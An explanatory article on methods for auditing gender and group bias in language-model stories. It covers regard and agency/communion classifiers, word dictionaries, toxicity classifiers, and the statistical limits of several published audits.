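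To score new text automatically, Sheng and colleagues trained BERT on 212 of the sentences. Its accuracy was 78% on sentences about respect and 79% on sentences about occupations. That was more than 20 points better than any alternative they tried, including using a sentiment tool's output as the regard score. But the test set had only 30 sentences, so chance could have moved the overall figure by about 15 points in either direction. A later version has a reported accuracy of 84%.

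These figures apply to sentences much like the training data. Because the classifier had been trained on so few groups, Dhamala and colleagues used it in their audit only for women and men and for African and European Americans, not for Asian or Latino Americans or the religions in their dataset. Hiding the group's name doesn't fully solve this problem, because prejudices differ in content. For example, training sentences about six groups may include few of the accusations that people typically make against Muslims or Jews.

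Stories also differ from the training sentences in form. Sheng and colleagues trained the classifier with a limit of 50 tokens, just about enough for the three sentences about Thomas and the bridge. Every training sentence also began with the person toward whom regard was being scored, so the classifier had little chance to learn to tell several characters apart. When Thomas calls the latecomers idiots, the classifier might lower its score because of the insult, regardless of who insulted whom. An auditor could score each sentence about Thomas separately, but would have to decide which sentences are about him and would lose the context that shows whether he was joking.

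## How are communion and agency scored?

Thomas, who organises the repair of the bridge, and Rebecca, who feeds the stranded families, could get the same regard score but different agency and communion scores. Some auditors run a classifier that labels text as either agentic or communal. Others count words from two dictionaries, one for each quality.

### Two dimensions of judgement

The psychologist David Bakan introduced the terms agency and communion in 1966. He used agency to mean individuals' striving to protect and assert themselves, and communion to mean their wish to be part of something larger. Social psychologists later treated the two as dimensions on which people judge one another. *Navigating the Social World*, a joint paper by Abele, Ellemers and other proponents of five competing theories, describes agency as "getting ahead" and communion as "getting along". It divides agency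 into ability and assertiveness, and communion into friendliness and morality.

The stereotype content model, one of the five theories, calls communion "warmth" and agency "competence". Warmth is whether a group means well, and competence is whether it can act on its intentions. In many countries, people see the rich as competent but cold and the elderly as warm but incompetent. They tend to see the middle class as both warm and competent, and homeless people as neither. All four combinations occur, so how warm a group seems doesn't determine how competent it seems.

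Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016), in *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, objected that earlier researchers had fixed the two dimensions in advance. They instead asked people how similar various groups were, without telling them which qualities to compare, and worked out which qualities best explained the answers. Their model has three dimensions: agency (which here includes socioeconomic success), conservative or progressive beliefs, and communion. A later review, *Dimensions of Stereotypes About Groups*, lists six, namely the four facets above plus status and beliefs.

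Baumler and Daumé took their personality stereotypes from the three-dimensional model. Their participants wrote about a student who might be competitive or unassertive (agency), a detective who might or might not be trustworthy (communion) and a speaker at a town hall who might be conservative or liberal (beliefs). A classifier with only the labels "agentic" and "communal" cannot measure beliefs.

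Gender audits use agency and communion because common stereotypes divide along them. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) write in *Contaminated Collaboration* that people ascribe agentic qualities to men and communal ones to women. Martin and Slepian (2017) go further and argue that "masculine" and "feminine" are the everyday labels for these two dimensions.

*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu et al., 2023) cites research on recommendation letters in which writers described women in more communal terms, while readers considered agentic candidates more hireable. A language model that praises women for warmth and men for leadership could therefore put women at a disadvantage even if everything it writes is positive.

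### A classifier trained on rewritten biographies

Wan and colleagues wanted to test letters written by ChatGPT and another model, Alpaca, but found no existing classifier for agency. They made one in three steps:

1. They took real biographies that other researchers had collected from the web.
2. They had ChatGPT rewrite each biography in an agentic version, which stressed qualities such as leadership, and a communal version. The instructions included definitions based on social science and a few examples.
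3. They trained BERT to tell the two versions apart, using 80% of the texts for training, 10% for choosing the best version of the model and 10% for testing.

The test accuracy was about 90%. However, the paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the dataset: 400 biographies per category, or 800 in total, in one place and around 600 in total in another. The test set therefore had only 60 to 80 texts, so chance could have moved the accuracy by about seven percentage points in either direction.

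A larger problem is that Wan and colleagues trained the classifier on biographies but applied it to single sentences to calculate what percentage of each letter was agentic. A sentence may contain only one of the many clues found in a biography, or none. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) reports that the same classifier was only 66% accurate in a later test on single sentences. An auditor who relied on the original 90% would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on sentences.

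### The LAC dataset

Wan and Chang built the Language Agency Classification (LAC) dataset to train a sentence classifier. They started with Wikipedia biographies and removed the first two sentences and the last sentence of each, which usually give dates and other facts rather than describe the person. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each remaining sentence in an agentic version and a communal version. Their instructions defined "agentic" as more achievement-oriented and "communal" as more social or service-oriented.

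Rewriting every sentence in both an agentic and a communal version helps with gender audits. If the original biographies described men as leaders more often than women, a classifier trained on them directly might learn to treat "he" as a sign of agency. In the rewritten data, each man and woman starts out with as many agentic sentences as communal ones.

Two native English speakers then labelled the sentences as agentic, communal or neutral. The final label was the majority among their two labels and the intended label of ChatGPT's version. A third person decided the few cases without a majority. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, but this figure includes the intended label as one of the three raters. Wan and Chang also removed ambiguous sentences. Of the 3,724 sentences in the published dataset, 1,914 are labelled agentic, 1,810 communal and none neutral.

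BERT labelled 342 of the 373 test sentences correctly, an accuracy of 91.69%. This is more reliable than the earlier 90%, since chance would move it by only about three points. But ChatGPT had deliberately made these sentences agentic or communal, and people had then removed the unclear cases, whereas the sentences in stories are not selected this way.

Wan and Chang also tried using an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier to measure agency. It was 52% accurate, slightly worse than labeling every sentence agentic (53%). Sentiment therefore cannot substitute for agency, at least in biographies, where the agentic and communal versions of a sentence are usually both positive.

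### Scoring a five-sentence story

Hossain and colleagues used the LAC classifier to score essays with a simple formula:

agency score = number of sentences labelled agentic / total number of sentences

The table applies it to a short story about Rebecca. The middle columns give a human reading, and the last column gives labels that a classifier might assign.

| Sentence | Shows agency? | Shows communion? | Label |
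|---|---|---|---|
| Rain fell on the village all night. | No | No | Agentic |
| By morning the bridge was gone. | No | No | Agentic |
| Rebecca drew up a plan and gave every neighbour a job. | Yes | No | Agentic |
| She led the work patiently and thanked each helper. | Yes | Yes | Communal |
| That evening she comforted a frightened child. | No | Yes | Communal |

Three of the five labels are agentic, so the score is 0.60. But only the sentences about the plan and the frightened child have obvious labels. Depending on how the classifier labels the other three, the story could score from 0.20 to 0.80.

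Wan and Chang instead report the "ratio gap", the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones. For Rebecca's story it is 60 − 40 = 20 points. Because the two percentages add up to 100, the ratio gap contains the same information as the agency score, but differences between groups look twice as large. In a set of human-written biographies, Wan and Chang's classifier labelled 68.9% of the sentences about men and 63.8% of those about women as agentic, a difference of 5.1 points in agentic sentences and 10.1 points in the ratio gap. Comparing audits therefore requires checking which measure each one used.

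### One scale for two qualities

The classifier places everyone on a single line with agency at one end and communion at the other, although in psychology a person can be high in both or low in both. Of the four groups from the stereotype content model, the rich would be at the agentic end and the elderly at the communal end. The middle class and the homeless would both fall in between, although their stereotypes are opposites. A story about a warm, effective leader could get the same score as one about someone cruel and idle.

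The forced choice also makes a lower score hard to interpret. Suppose a story has three agentic and two communal sentences, for a score of 0.60. If the model adds three sentences about the heroine's kindness, the score falls to 3/8, or 0.38, although she is no less assertive. Hossain and colleagues interpret lower scores in essays about women as a suppression of female agency, but extra communal sentences could also explain them.

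Sentences about the weather or the landscape make a real gap between two groups look smaller when they make up the same share of both groups' stories and get the same labels. If half of all sentences are scenery, for example, a 20-point gap in the rest becomes a 10-point gap overall.

A difference in the amount of scenery can create a gap in agency scores even when the sentences about people are equally agentic. Suppose that half of the sentences about people are agentic in both Thomas's and Rebecca's stories, but scenery makes up 60% of the sentences in Thomas's stories and 20% in Rebecca's. If the classifier labels all scenery agentic, Thomas's stories score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 and Rebecca's score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, a 20-point gap due entirely to scenery.

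A single scale has some merit when an audit compares only two groups. Abele and colleagues describe a pattern called compensation, in which people often judge the more powerful of two groups as more competent than warm and the other as more warm than competent. If a language model's stories show the same pattern for men and women, agency and communion will move in opposite directions, and one number will capture much of the difference. Testing whether they do requires measuring agency and communion separately.

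### Counting words instead

A dictionary provides these separate measurements. For each quality, a program counts the words in the text that are on the relevant list and divides by the text's length:

rate = 1,000 × number of matching words / total number of words

A 150-word story with six agentic and three communal words has an agency rate of 40 and a communion rate of 20 per 1,000 words. Describing a character as a warm leader can raise both rates. A sentence about the weather adds to the story's length but not to either count, unless it contains a listed word.

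A word list may miss most of a story's content. Wan and colleagues used one with ten agentic entries, including "ambitio*" (which covers "ambition" and "ambitious"), "daring" and "outspoken". None of them appears in the story where Thomas draws up a plan and gives every neighbour a job, so his agency rate would be zero. Their communal list includes "warm", which would match "everyone was warm and singing" in Rebecca's story, although the word there refers to temperature.

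Psychologists have built longer dictionaries. *The big two dictionaries* (Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2019) presents one for agency and one for communion, tested in four studies. Both follow the approach of Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a widely used program that counts words by psychological category. *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method* (Nicolas, Bai and Fiske) provides finer categories that distinguish high from low ability, assertiveness, sociability and morality, so an auditor can tell a character described as lazy from one whose ability is never mentioned.

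Wan and Chang argue that word matching is too inaccurate, because it labelled only 46.65% of their test sentences correctly. A program that called every sentence communal would have exactly the same accuracy, since 174 of the 373 test sentences were communal, and its F1 scores would also match the reported ones. Presumably most sentences contained no word from the lists, and the word matcher labelled them communal by default. The test shows that those lists often find nothing in a single sentence, but not how well a dictionary works over thousands of whole stories, where an auditor compares rates and needs no default label.

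### *Once Upon a Bias*

Muthukumarana and colleagues used both sets of dictionaries on their 62,873 bedtime stories. Each prompt asked for a story of 100 to 200 words with one main character and a clear moral. The son or daughter mentioned in a prompt was only the listener, so a story for a son could still have a heroine.

The program recognised phrases and word stems as well as whole words, and it skipped negated words, so "not brave" did not count as "brave". It counted words about all the characters, not just the main one. For the comparison, Muthukumarana and colleagues matched stories by model, country and narrator, which left 62,711 stories. A statistical model then estimated the difference between sons and daughters within these matched sets. The results for the main categories were as follows, in matches per 1,000 words:

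| Category | Stories for daughters | Stories for sons | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |

The differences in agency and communion are far larger than chance would explain, but small in any one story. In a story of 150 words, they amount to about 0.4 more agentic words and 0.5 fewer communal words for a son, so a parent who read a single story would be unlikely to notice them.

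The finer categories reveal changes that a single communion score would have hidden. In stories for sons, words for sociability became much less common, while words for morality became slightly more common. Words for low morality rose by 19%, perhaps because these stories contained more villains or more misbehaviour for the moral to correct.

For each of the 12 narrators and 35 countries, stories for sons had more agentic and fewer communal words on average than stories for daughters. The increase in agency ranged from 0.4% for families from the Philippines to 16% for families from Iran. The narrator's gender made little difference to agency or communion overall, but it did affect sociability words, which were 11% less common for sons than for daughters when the narrator was a woman and 18% less common when the narrator was a man.

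Muthukumarana and colleagues also calculated the ratio of agentic to communal words, which measures the balance between the two roughly as the classifier's single scale does. The ratio was 16% higher in stories for sons. It was also higher for sons in each of the 15 models with enough usable stories, although the difference for Mistral 7B could have been due to chance. The largest difference, 49%, was in stories by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

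A ratio of agentic to communal words doesn't show which kind of word changed. In two of the other models, the ratio was higher in stories for sons than in stories for daughters, by about 8% for GPT-4.1 and about 10% for Google's Gemma 3 12B. GPT-4.1 used 6% fewer communal words for sons and hardly changed its use of agentic words, while Gemma used 10% more agentic words and hardly changed its use of communal ones. Correcting the bias would therefore require giving sons more warmth in GPT-4.1's stories and daughters more initiative in Gemma's.

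The career dictionary suited the stories poorly. Muthukumarana and colleagues used a list of eight words from an earlier test of bias. Wan and colleagues print such a list, with entries such as "salary", "corporation" and "management", which rarely occur in bedtime stories. The program found only 320 matches in the whole collection. The career rate was 112% higher for sons, but with so few matches, this difference is weak evidence of how the stories portray work.

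### Do the counts match what readers see?

In the human check on 50 pairs of stories, each pair had one story for a daughter and one for a son from the same model, narrator and country. Three reviewers compared the two on a five-point scale for each quality. Their instructions were to judge the characters, their actions and the overall message rather than individual words. Besides communion and agency, they judged qualities such as ability and emphasis on family, for which the word rates matched their judgements even less closely:

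| Quality | Rank correlation (ρ) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Communion | 0.67 | 0.47 to 0.81 |
| Agency | 0.25 | includes zero |
| Ability | 0.04 | includes zero |
| Family | 0.12 | includes zero |

The communion dictionary evidently captures much of what readers perceive as warmth, so the 6.7% difference in communal words is decent evidence that stories for daughters come across as warmer. The 8.5% difference in agentic words is solid evidence that the vocabulary differs, but much weaker evidence that the characters in stories for sons take more initiative. Muthukumarana and colleagues similarly treat their large-scale results mainly as differences in language use.

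Chance may explain part of the weak result for agency. A 150-word story contains only about five agentic words, so a difference of one or two can change which story in a pair scores higher. But communal words are nearly as rare, at about seven per story, and their counts matched the reviewers' judgements well. With only 50 pairs, the true correlation for agency could also be somewhat higher than 0.25.

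Another likely reason is that stories express agency through what people do. According to the abstract of *Verbs are associated with agency* (Pietraszkiewicz and Formanowicz, 2023), both communion and agency can be detected from the meaning of individual words, but only agency can also be detected from a whole class of words, verbs. "She climbed the tower and cut the rope" shows initiative without an adjective such as "bold" or "independent". A dictionary could include "climbed" and "cut", but it would then also count them in "prices climbed" and "he cut his finger". A classifier that processes whole sentences could in principle tell these uses apart, which is the best argument for using one even though it forces a choice between communion and agency.

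## What have audits of stories found with these classifiers?

Baumler and Daumé scored the same stories for toxicity, sentiment and agency, so their results allow a direct comparison of the three kinds of classifier. These results are in an appendix because they mainly studied whether a phone keyboard's word suggestions make people's stories more or less stereotyped.

### Stories written on a phone

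Baumler and Daumé recruited 500 people online, of whom 414 finished the study and passed an instruction-following check. Each participant wrote seven short stories on a phone, continuing a given opening by at least 100 characters. For 340 participants, the keyboard suggested up to three next words at a time, which came from Meta's language model Llama 2-Chat 7B. The other 74 wrote without suggestions. Server problems made 33 stories unusable, which left 2,865.

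The openings introduced a doctor, a new president, someone about to marry, a student in a project group, a detective's partner, a teacher and a speaker at a town hall meeting. Hidden instructions specified what kind of character the language model should suggest. For the president, for example, it suggested either a man, which fit the stereotype, or a woman, which went against it. Participants who received suggestions got a random mix of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical ones over the seven stories, partly to keep them from guessing the study's purpose.

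A larger language model labelled the characters' gender. Suggestions that followed the gender stereotype did not significantly change the characters' gender, while suggestions that went against it had some effect but never reversed the pattern. Without suggestions, people made the president a man about 15 times as often as a woman. When the keyboard suggested a woman, the ratio of men to women fell to 2.4. For the detective's partner, it fell from 6.4 to 1.4. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a keyboard suggested men and women equally often, only about a quarter of the stories would give the detective a female partner.

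### Toxicity, sentiment and agency in three scenarios

The classifier results cover the three scenarios in which the opening fixed the gender of the character of interest. These characters were a student (Abby or John), a teacher (Mrs. or Mr. Brown) and a speaker at a town hall (Rebecca or Thomas). For each scenario and classifier, Baumler and Daumé compared the average score of stories about the woman with that of stories about the man, separately for stories written with and without suggestions. They adjusted the p-values for these 18 comparisons to account for the large number of tests in the study. A p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real gap.

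Toxicity was low throughout, and none of the six toxicity comparisons was significant. In the highest-scoring story, Rebecca calls other people's ideas "really stupid and bland", and they shout at her. Her words are aimed at other people, like Thomas's insult in the bridge story, but the story still raises Rebecca's toxicity average. When almost all scores are near zero, a few such stories can decide which group has the higher average. The lack of a significant gap therefore shows that open insults were rare, but it is weak evidence about whether the stories treated men and women alike.

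Sentiment differed in one comparison. Among stories written with suggestions, those about Abby were more positive than those about John, with an adjusted p-value of 0.046 and a Cohen's d of 0.27. As the primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains, Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread within the groups:

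d = (average for women − average for men) / pooled standard deviation

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 means that a random story about Abby is more positive than a random story about John 58% of the time. With no gap, this would be 50%.

Agency differed in two scenarios. With suggestions, stories about Thomas were more agentic than those about Rebecca (d = 0.42), and stories about Mr. Brown were more agentic than those about Mrs. Brown (d = 0.38). By the same bell-curve calculation, the man's story would be more agentic about 62% of the time in the first scenario and 61% in the second.

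The positive communion figures in Baumler and Daumé's results table mean that the stories about the woman, Abby, were more communal and those about the man, John, more agentic. The classifier has a single scale on which more communion means less agency. Baumler and Daumé's text discusses agency, so a reader could mistake the figures for agency scores and conclude the opposite. The sentiment result shows the direction of subtraction. Abby's stories were more positive than John's and the sentiment figure is positive, so Baumler and Daumé subtracted the men's average from the women's.

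### Did the suggestions widen the gap?

Baumler and Daumé write that the model's bias toward agentic men "may leak into co-written stories". They also say that suggestions widened the sentiment gap between Abby and John. To support either claim, the gap should be larger with suggestions than without them.

For most of the non-significant results, the table gives only t, the gap divided by its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation). But t and the sample size are enough to recover d. If the two groups are about equally large and contain N stories in total, t is approximately d × √N / 2. Solving for d, and using the degrees of freedom (df = N − 2) that the table lists in place of N, gives

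d ≈ 2t / √df

For the town hall stories written without suggestions, t is 1.808 and df is 72, so d is about 2 × 1.808 / √72 = 0.43. This formula comes within 0.01 of the d values that Baumler and Daumé report for four of the gaps. The table below gives their reported values where they exist and calculated values elsewhere. Positive values mean that stories about the woman scored higher.

| Measure and scenario | d without suggestions | d with suggestions |
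|---|---|---|
| Communion, student | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Communion, teacher | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Communion, town hall | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment, student | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Sentiment, teacher | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment, town hall | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Toxicity, student | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Toxicity, teacher | 0.24 | −0.13 |
| Toxicity, town hall | 0.26 | 0.13 |

In the town hall scenario, the communion gap was practically the same with and without suggestions. In the other two scenarios, it was larger without them. People who wrote entirely by themselves already made the men more agentic, so the model isn't needed to explain why people with suggestions did so too. The model may still have contributed, since its words replaced some that people would otherwise have typed. Its bias could have replaced theirs, leaving the gap about as large as before.

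In the student scenario, the suggestions may even have reduced the gap. The hidden instructions had the model suggest competitive behaviour in some stories and unassertive behaviour in others, about equally often for Abby and John. This would tend to make the characters more alike than if people had used only their own ideas.

Sample size explains why two communion gaps were significant with suggestions and none were without. Each scenario had 334 to 339 stories with suggestions but only 73 or 74 without. If the true gap were 0.42 in both conditions, 334 stories would produce a significant result about 97% of the time and 74 stories only about 43% of the time, even before any adjustment for the number of tests. The largest gap in the table, 0.57 for the unassisted teacher stories, narrowly missed significance with an adjusted p-value of 0.06.

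*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls it "very common but incorrect" to conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. An example in *Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* has a gap with p = 0.037 on one occasion and p = 0.116 on another, although a plot of the data shows no sign that the gap changed. Even much more dissimilar p-values can be compatible with equal effects. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p = 0.005, which most researchers would consider strong evidence, with p = 0.2, which most would dismiss. If these came from two identical experiments, the results would be only about 1.1 standard errors apart, which could easily happen by chance.

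### Testing the change directly

An interaction test asks whether the gap itself changed. For one scenario and one classifier, an auditor could fit this equation to all the stories, with and without suggestions:

score = a + b × woman + c × suggestions + e × woman × suggestions + error

"Woman" is 1 for stories about the woman and 0 for stories about the man, and "suggestions" is 1 for stories written with suggestions and 0 for the others. The gap between the woman and the man is b without suggestions and b + e with them, so the auditor tests whether e, the change in the gap, differs from zero.

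Fitting the equation requires the individual scores, but the effect sizes allow a rough version. The standard error of d is about 2/√N, which is 0.23 for 74 stories and 0.11 for 334. The standard error of the difference between the two is √(0.23² + 0.11²), or about 0.26, so a 95% interval extends about 0.5 in each direction:

| Gap | Change with suggestions | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
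| Communion, student | −0.16 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| Communion, teacher | −0.19 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| Communion, town hall | 0.00 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Sentiment, student | +0.29 | −0.2 to 0.8 |

None of the changes is distinguishable from zero. The sentiment gap between Abby and John is the only one of the four that grew, and it grew by 1.1 standard errors. The intervals are also too wide to rule out a leak, because the true communion gap could have widened by 0.3, a sizeable effect, in any of the scenarios. For a single scenario, a study would need about 1,570 stories in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2.

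Muthukumarana and colleagues found that the narrator's gender made little difference to agency, using an interaction test with 41,605 bedtime stories. Words of agency were 7.5% more common for sons than for daughters when the narrator was a woman and 9.6% more common when the narrator was a man. The sample was large enough to rule out a large effect, since the 95% interval for the change in the son–daughter ratio ran from a 1% decrease to a 5% increase. By contrast, the effect of Baumler and Daumé's suggestions could have been large in either direction.

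### Student essays with a biased assistant

Hossain and colleagues designed an experiment to address the question that the keyboard study leaves open. In a supervised computer lab, 123 undergraduates each read a short biography of a fictional student and wrote a career plan for that person. Each of the four biographies had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. One group of participants had no AI help. A second group used the language model Llama 3.3 70B with neutral instructions to rely on the person's experience and skills. A third group used the same model with hidden instructions to steer men and women toward stereotypical careers.

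A claim that a model's bias leaks into people's writing presupposes that the model is biased, so Hossain and colleagues first had it write 1,600 essays on its own. With the biased instructions, the agency score (the share of sentences labelled agentic) was 0.34 higher in the model's essays about men than in those about women. With the neutral ones, the difference was 0.02. The students' essays then gave these averages:

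| Condition | Essays about men | Essays about women | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 0.66 |
| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 0.22 |
| Biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 1.51 |

The interaction test was significant (p = 0.014), so the three gaps differed by more than chance would readily explain, but the test does not show which conditions differed. The conditions can be compared in pairs using each gap's standard error, which is the gap divided by its t-value. The gap with the biased assistant was 0.21 larger than with the neutral one, or about 3.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a difference. It was 0.125 larger than without AI, but that is only about 1.7 standard errors (p ≈ 0.09). Hossain and colleagues write that the biased assistant produced a significantly larger gap than both other conditions, which is too strong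 for the comparison with unassisted writing.

Two other results make it more likely that the biased assistant did change what students wrote. Essays about women were less agentic with the biased assistant than without AI (p = 0.037). With the biased assistant, 71% of essays also recommended an occupation in which the person's own gender makes up more than 60% of US workers, compared with 45% without AI (p = 0.024). The career measure does not use the agency classifier, so classifier errors could not have produced this second result.

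Hossain and colleagues also suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce people's own stereotyping. The gap in agency scores between men and women was significant without AI and not significant with the neutral assistant, but this again does not show that the two gaps differ. The difference between them was 0.085, or about 1.2 standard errors. The gap was smaller with the assistant mostly because essays about men were less agentic, while the average for women barely changed.

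The experiment gives good evidence that an assistant instructed to stereotype can influence what people write. It does not show how much an ordinary assistant would influence them. Also, the classifier learned from biographical sentences, which are more like career plans than stories.

### Toxicity in children's stories

Researchers have also used toxicity classifiers to check whether generated stories are suitable for children. These studies compare stories from different sources, such as old books and language models, instead of stories about different groups of people.

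*Trustworthiness of Children Stories Generated by Large Language Models* (Bhandari and Brennan, 2023) compared 122 old stories, mostly folktales and fairy tales, with 10 stories published after 2000 and 6,100 generated by language models. OPT and LLaMA, which were not trained to follow instructions, generated 3,660 of these by continuing the old stories from their first sentence, first 256 tokens or first 512 tokens. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, generated the other 2,440. Bhandari and Brennan ran the toxicity classifier Detoxify on every sentence and calculated the percentage of sentences in each range of scores.

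The old stories scored as more toxic than the modern ones in all six of Detoxify's categories. The continuations by OPT and LLaMA resembled the old stories, and the more of an old story the models received, the more toxic their text became. Alpaca's stories mostly resembled the modern ones. A generated story's toxicity score can thus depend heavily on the prompt. An auditor who gave a model old stories about one group and modern stories about another would probably find a gap in toxicity that came from those stories.

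The comparison with modern stories is based on only ten of them. Bhandari and Brennan used percentages so that the different numbers of stories would not distort the result, but ten stories are still too few to be a reliable sample. None of the modern stories contained a sentence that scored as identity hate. If 5% of all modern children's stories contained such a sentence, a random sample of ten would still contain no such sentence about 60% of the time.

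Many of Alpaca's sentences scored as obscene when the prompt included the title of an old story, but none did when it included no title. Bhandari and Brennan suspect that the titles may have led the model to draw on old stories it had memorized. A classifier trained on internet comments could also mistake the words "cock" and "ass", which are common in old animal tales, for obscenities. Finding out which explanation is right would require reading the flagged sentences.

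More recent models score close to zero for toxicity. For *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs*, Shen, Gilda and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to write stories for children learning to read, from kindergarten to second grade. Each version of a model wrote ten stories for each of 129 reading lessons, or 1,290 stories. Average toxicity, again measured with Detoxify, was between 0.00 and 0.06. These averages are not directly comparable with the 2023 results, which are percentages of sentences.

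Shen and colleagues read the stories with unusually high scores. They found phrases such as "you're too fat" and "the pig can gag", and unfriendly characters such as rats. The first phrase could hurt a child, but the second is just a simple sentence like those beginners practise with. By their count, at most five stories in each set of 1,290 had such content.

Those few stories cannot account for the highest average, which was 0.06 for Granite 3.3 after basic training. Even if all five had the maximum score of 1, they would add only 5/1,290, or 0.004, to the set's average. Most of the 0.06 must have come from other stories, in which Shen and colleagues reported nothing objectionable. An auditor comparing two groups of stories with averages of 0.00 and 0.06 might therefore find a clear gap in toxicity scores without a corresponding difference in harmful content.

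In another version of the training, Shen and colleagues gave more weight to example stories that did well on five automatic measures, including low toxicity. Granite's average toxicity score fell from 0.06 to 0.02, but Apertus's rose from 0.00 to 0.02 and Llama 3's stayed at 0.01. Shen and colleagues used Detoxify both to weight the examples and to evaluate the results, so a lower score could mean that a model had learned to avoid whatever Detoxify scores as toxic, including harmless words. They acknowledge this problem and say they would need human ratings to rule it out.

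## Can a classifier's own bias create a false gap between groups?

A gap in toxicity scores may come from the stories or from the classifier. According to its Hugging Face model card, martin-ha's toxic-comment model labels this neutral definition as toxic: "Muslims are people who follow or practice Islam, an Abrahamic monotheistic religion." If an auditor used the model to compare stories about Muslim and Christian families, the stories about Muslims could score as more toxic even if both sets were equally polite.

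### Three AUCs for each group

The card rates the model on comments about nine groups, using three measures that Borkan and colleagues introduced. Each is an AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores above a random harmless one, but they compare different comments:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. A low value means that the model has trouble telling them apart.
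- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic comments that do not mention the group with harmless comments that do. A low value means that harmless comments about the group often outscore real insults elsewhere, so many of them will become false alarms.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless comments that do not mention the group with toxic comments that do. A low value means that the model is likely to miss toxic comments about the group.

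Suppose a model gives eight comments these scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the group | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.65, 0.90 |
| Does not mention it | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.60 |

Among the comments that mention the group, the toxic comment outscores the harmless one in three of the four pairs, so the subgroup AUC is 0.75. The toxic comments on other subjects outscore the harmless ones about the group in only two of four pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.50. The BNSP AUC is 1, because both toxic comments about the group outscore both harmless comments on other subjects. This model scores comments about the group too high, which causes false alarms but no misses.

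The card gives these figures for martin-ha's model:

| Group mentioned | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Number of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.689 | 0.811 | 0.880 | 108 |
| Jewish | 0.749 | 0.860 | 0.825 | 40 |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.795 | 0.706 | 0.972 | 56 |
| Black | 0.866 | 0.758 | 0.975 | 84 |
| White | 0.876 | 0.784 | 0.970 | 112 |
| Female | 0.898 | 0.887 | 0.948 | 306 |
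| Christian | 0.904 | 0.917 | 0.930 | 231 |
| Male | 0.922 | 0.862 | 0.967 | 225 |
| Mental illness | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.950 | 26 |

The model has its lowest subgroup AUC on comments about Muslims. Given one toxic and one harmless comment about Muslims, it scores the harmless one higher about 31% of the time. False alarms are worse for comments about gay and lesbian people (a BPSN AUC of 0.706) and Black people (0.758) than for comments about Muslims. Misses are worst for comments about Jews, which have the lowest BNSP AUC.

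A higher threshold for comments about gay and lesbian people would remove many false alarms, since toxic comments about them still score well above harmless comments on other subjects. No threshold would work well for comments about Muslims, because the scores of toxic and harmless ones overlap too much.

The size of the false gap in an audit depends on how much the classifier's errors differ between the two groups compared. Harmless comments about White people score too high almost as often as those about Black people, so a comparison of Black and White characters might show only a small false gap. Comparing either group with characters whose race the stories never mention could produce a larger one. The figures for women and men are fairly close, which is mildly encouraging for gender audits such as Baumler and Daumé's.

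These figures come from small samples. In the full dataset, 28% of comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, so the 56 comments about gay and lesbian people probably include about 16 toxic ones. By a standard formula, a sample that small gives the subgroup AUC a margin of error of about 0.14. The BPSN AUC has a smaller margin, about 0.07, because it compares the 40 or so harmless comments with hundreds of toxic ones on other subjects. The BPSN AUC for gay and lesbian people is clearly lower than the one for Christians, but its difference from the one for Black people could be due to chance. Mental illness is the only disability in the table, and its good figures come from 26 comments.

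### Why identity words raise the score

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced such false alarms to the training data. They studied a Jigsaw classifier that had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia discussion pages and gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. These figures are enough to estimate how many of the comments containing "gay" were toxic:

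share toxic = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

The same calculation for other words gives rough estimates, since Dixon and colleagues rounded the percentages:

| Word | In toxic comments | In all comments | Estimated share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

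If a classifier has learned little else about a comment, "toxic" is the better guess whenever the comment contains "gay". That guess would be right more often than not on those Wikipedia comments, but usually wrong on stories in which a gay character bakes bread or repairs a bridge. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes a similar weakness that researchers later found in a BERT-based classifier, which put too much weight on identity words and too little on the words around them.

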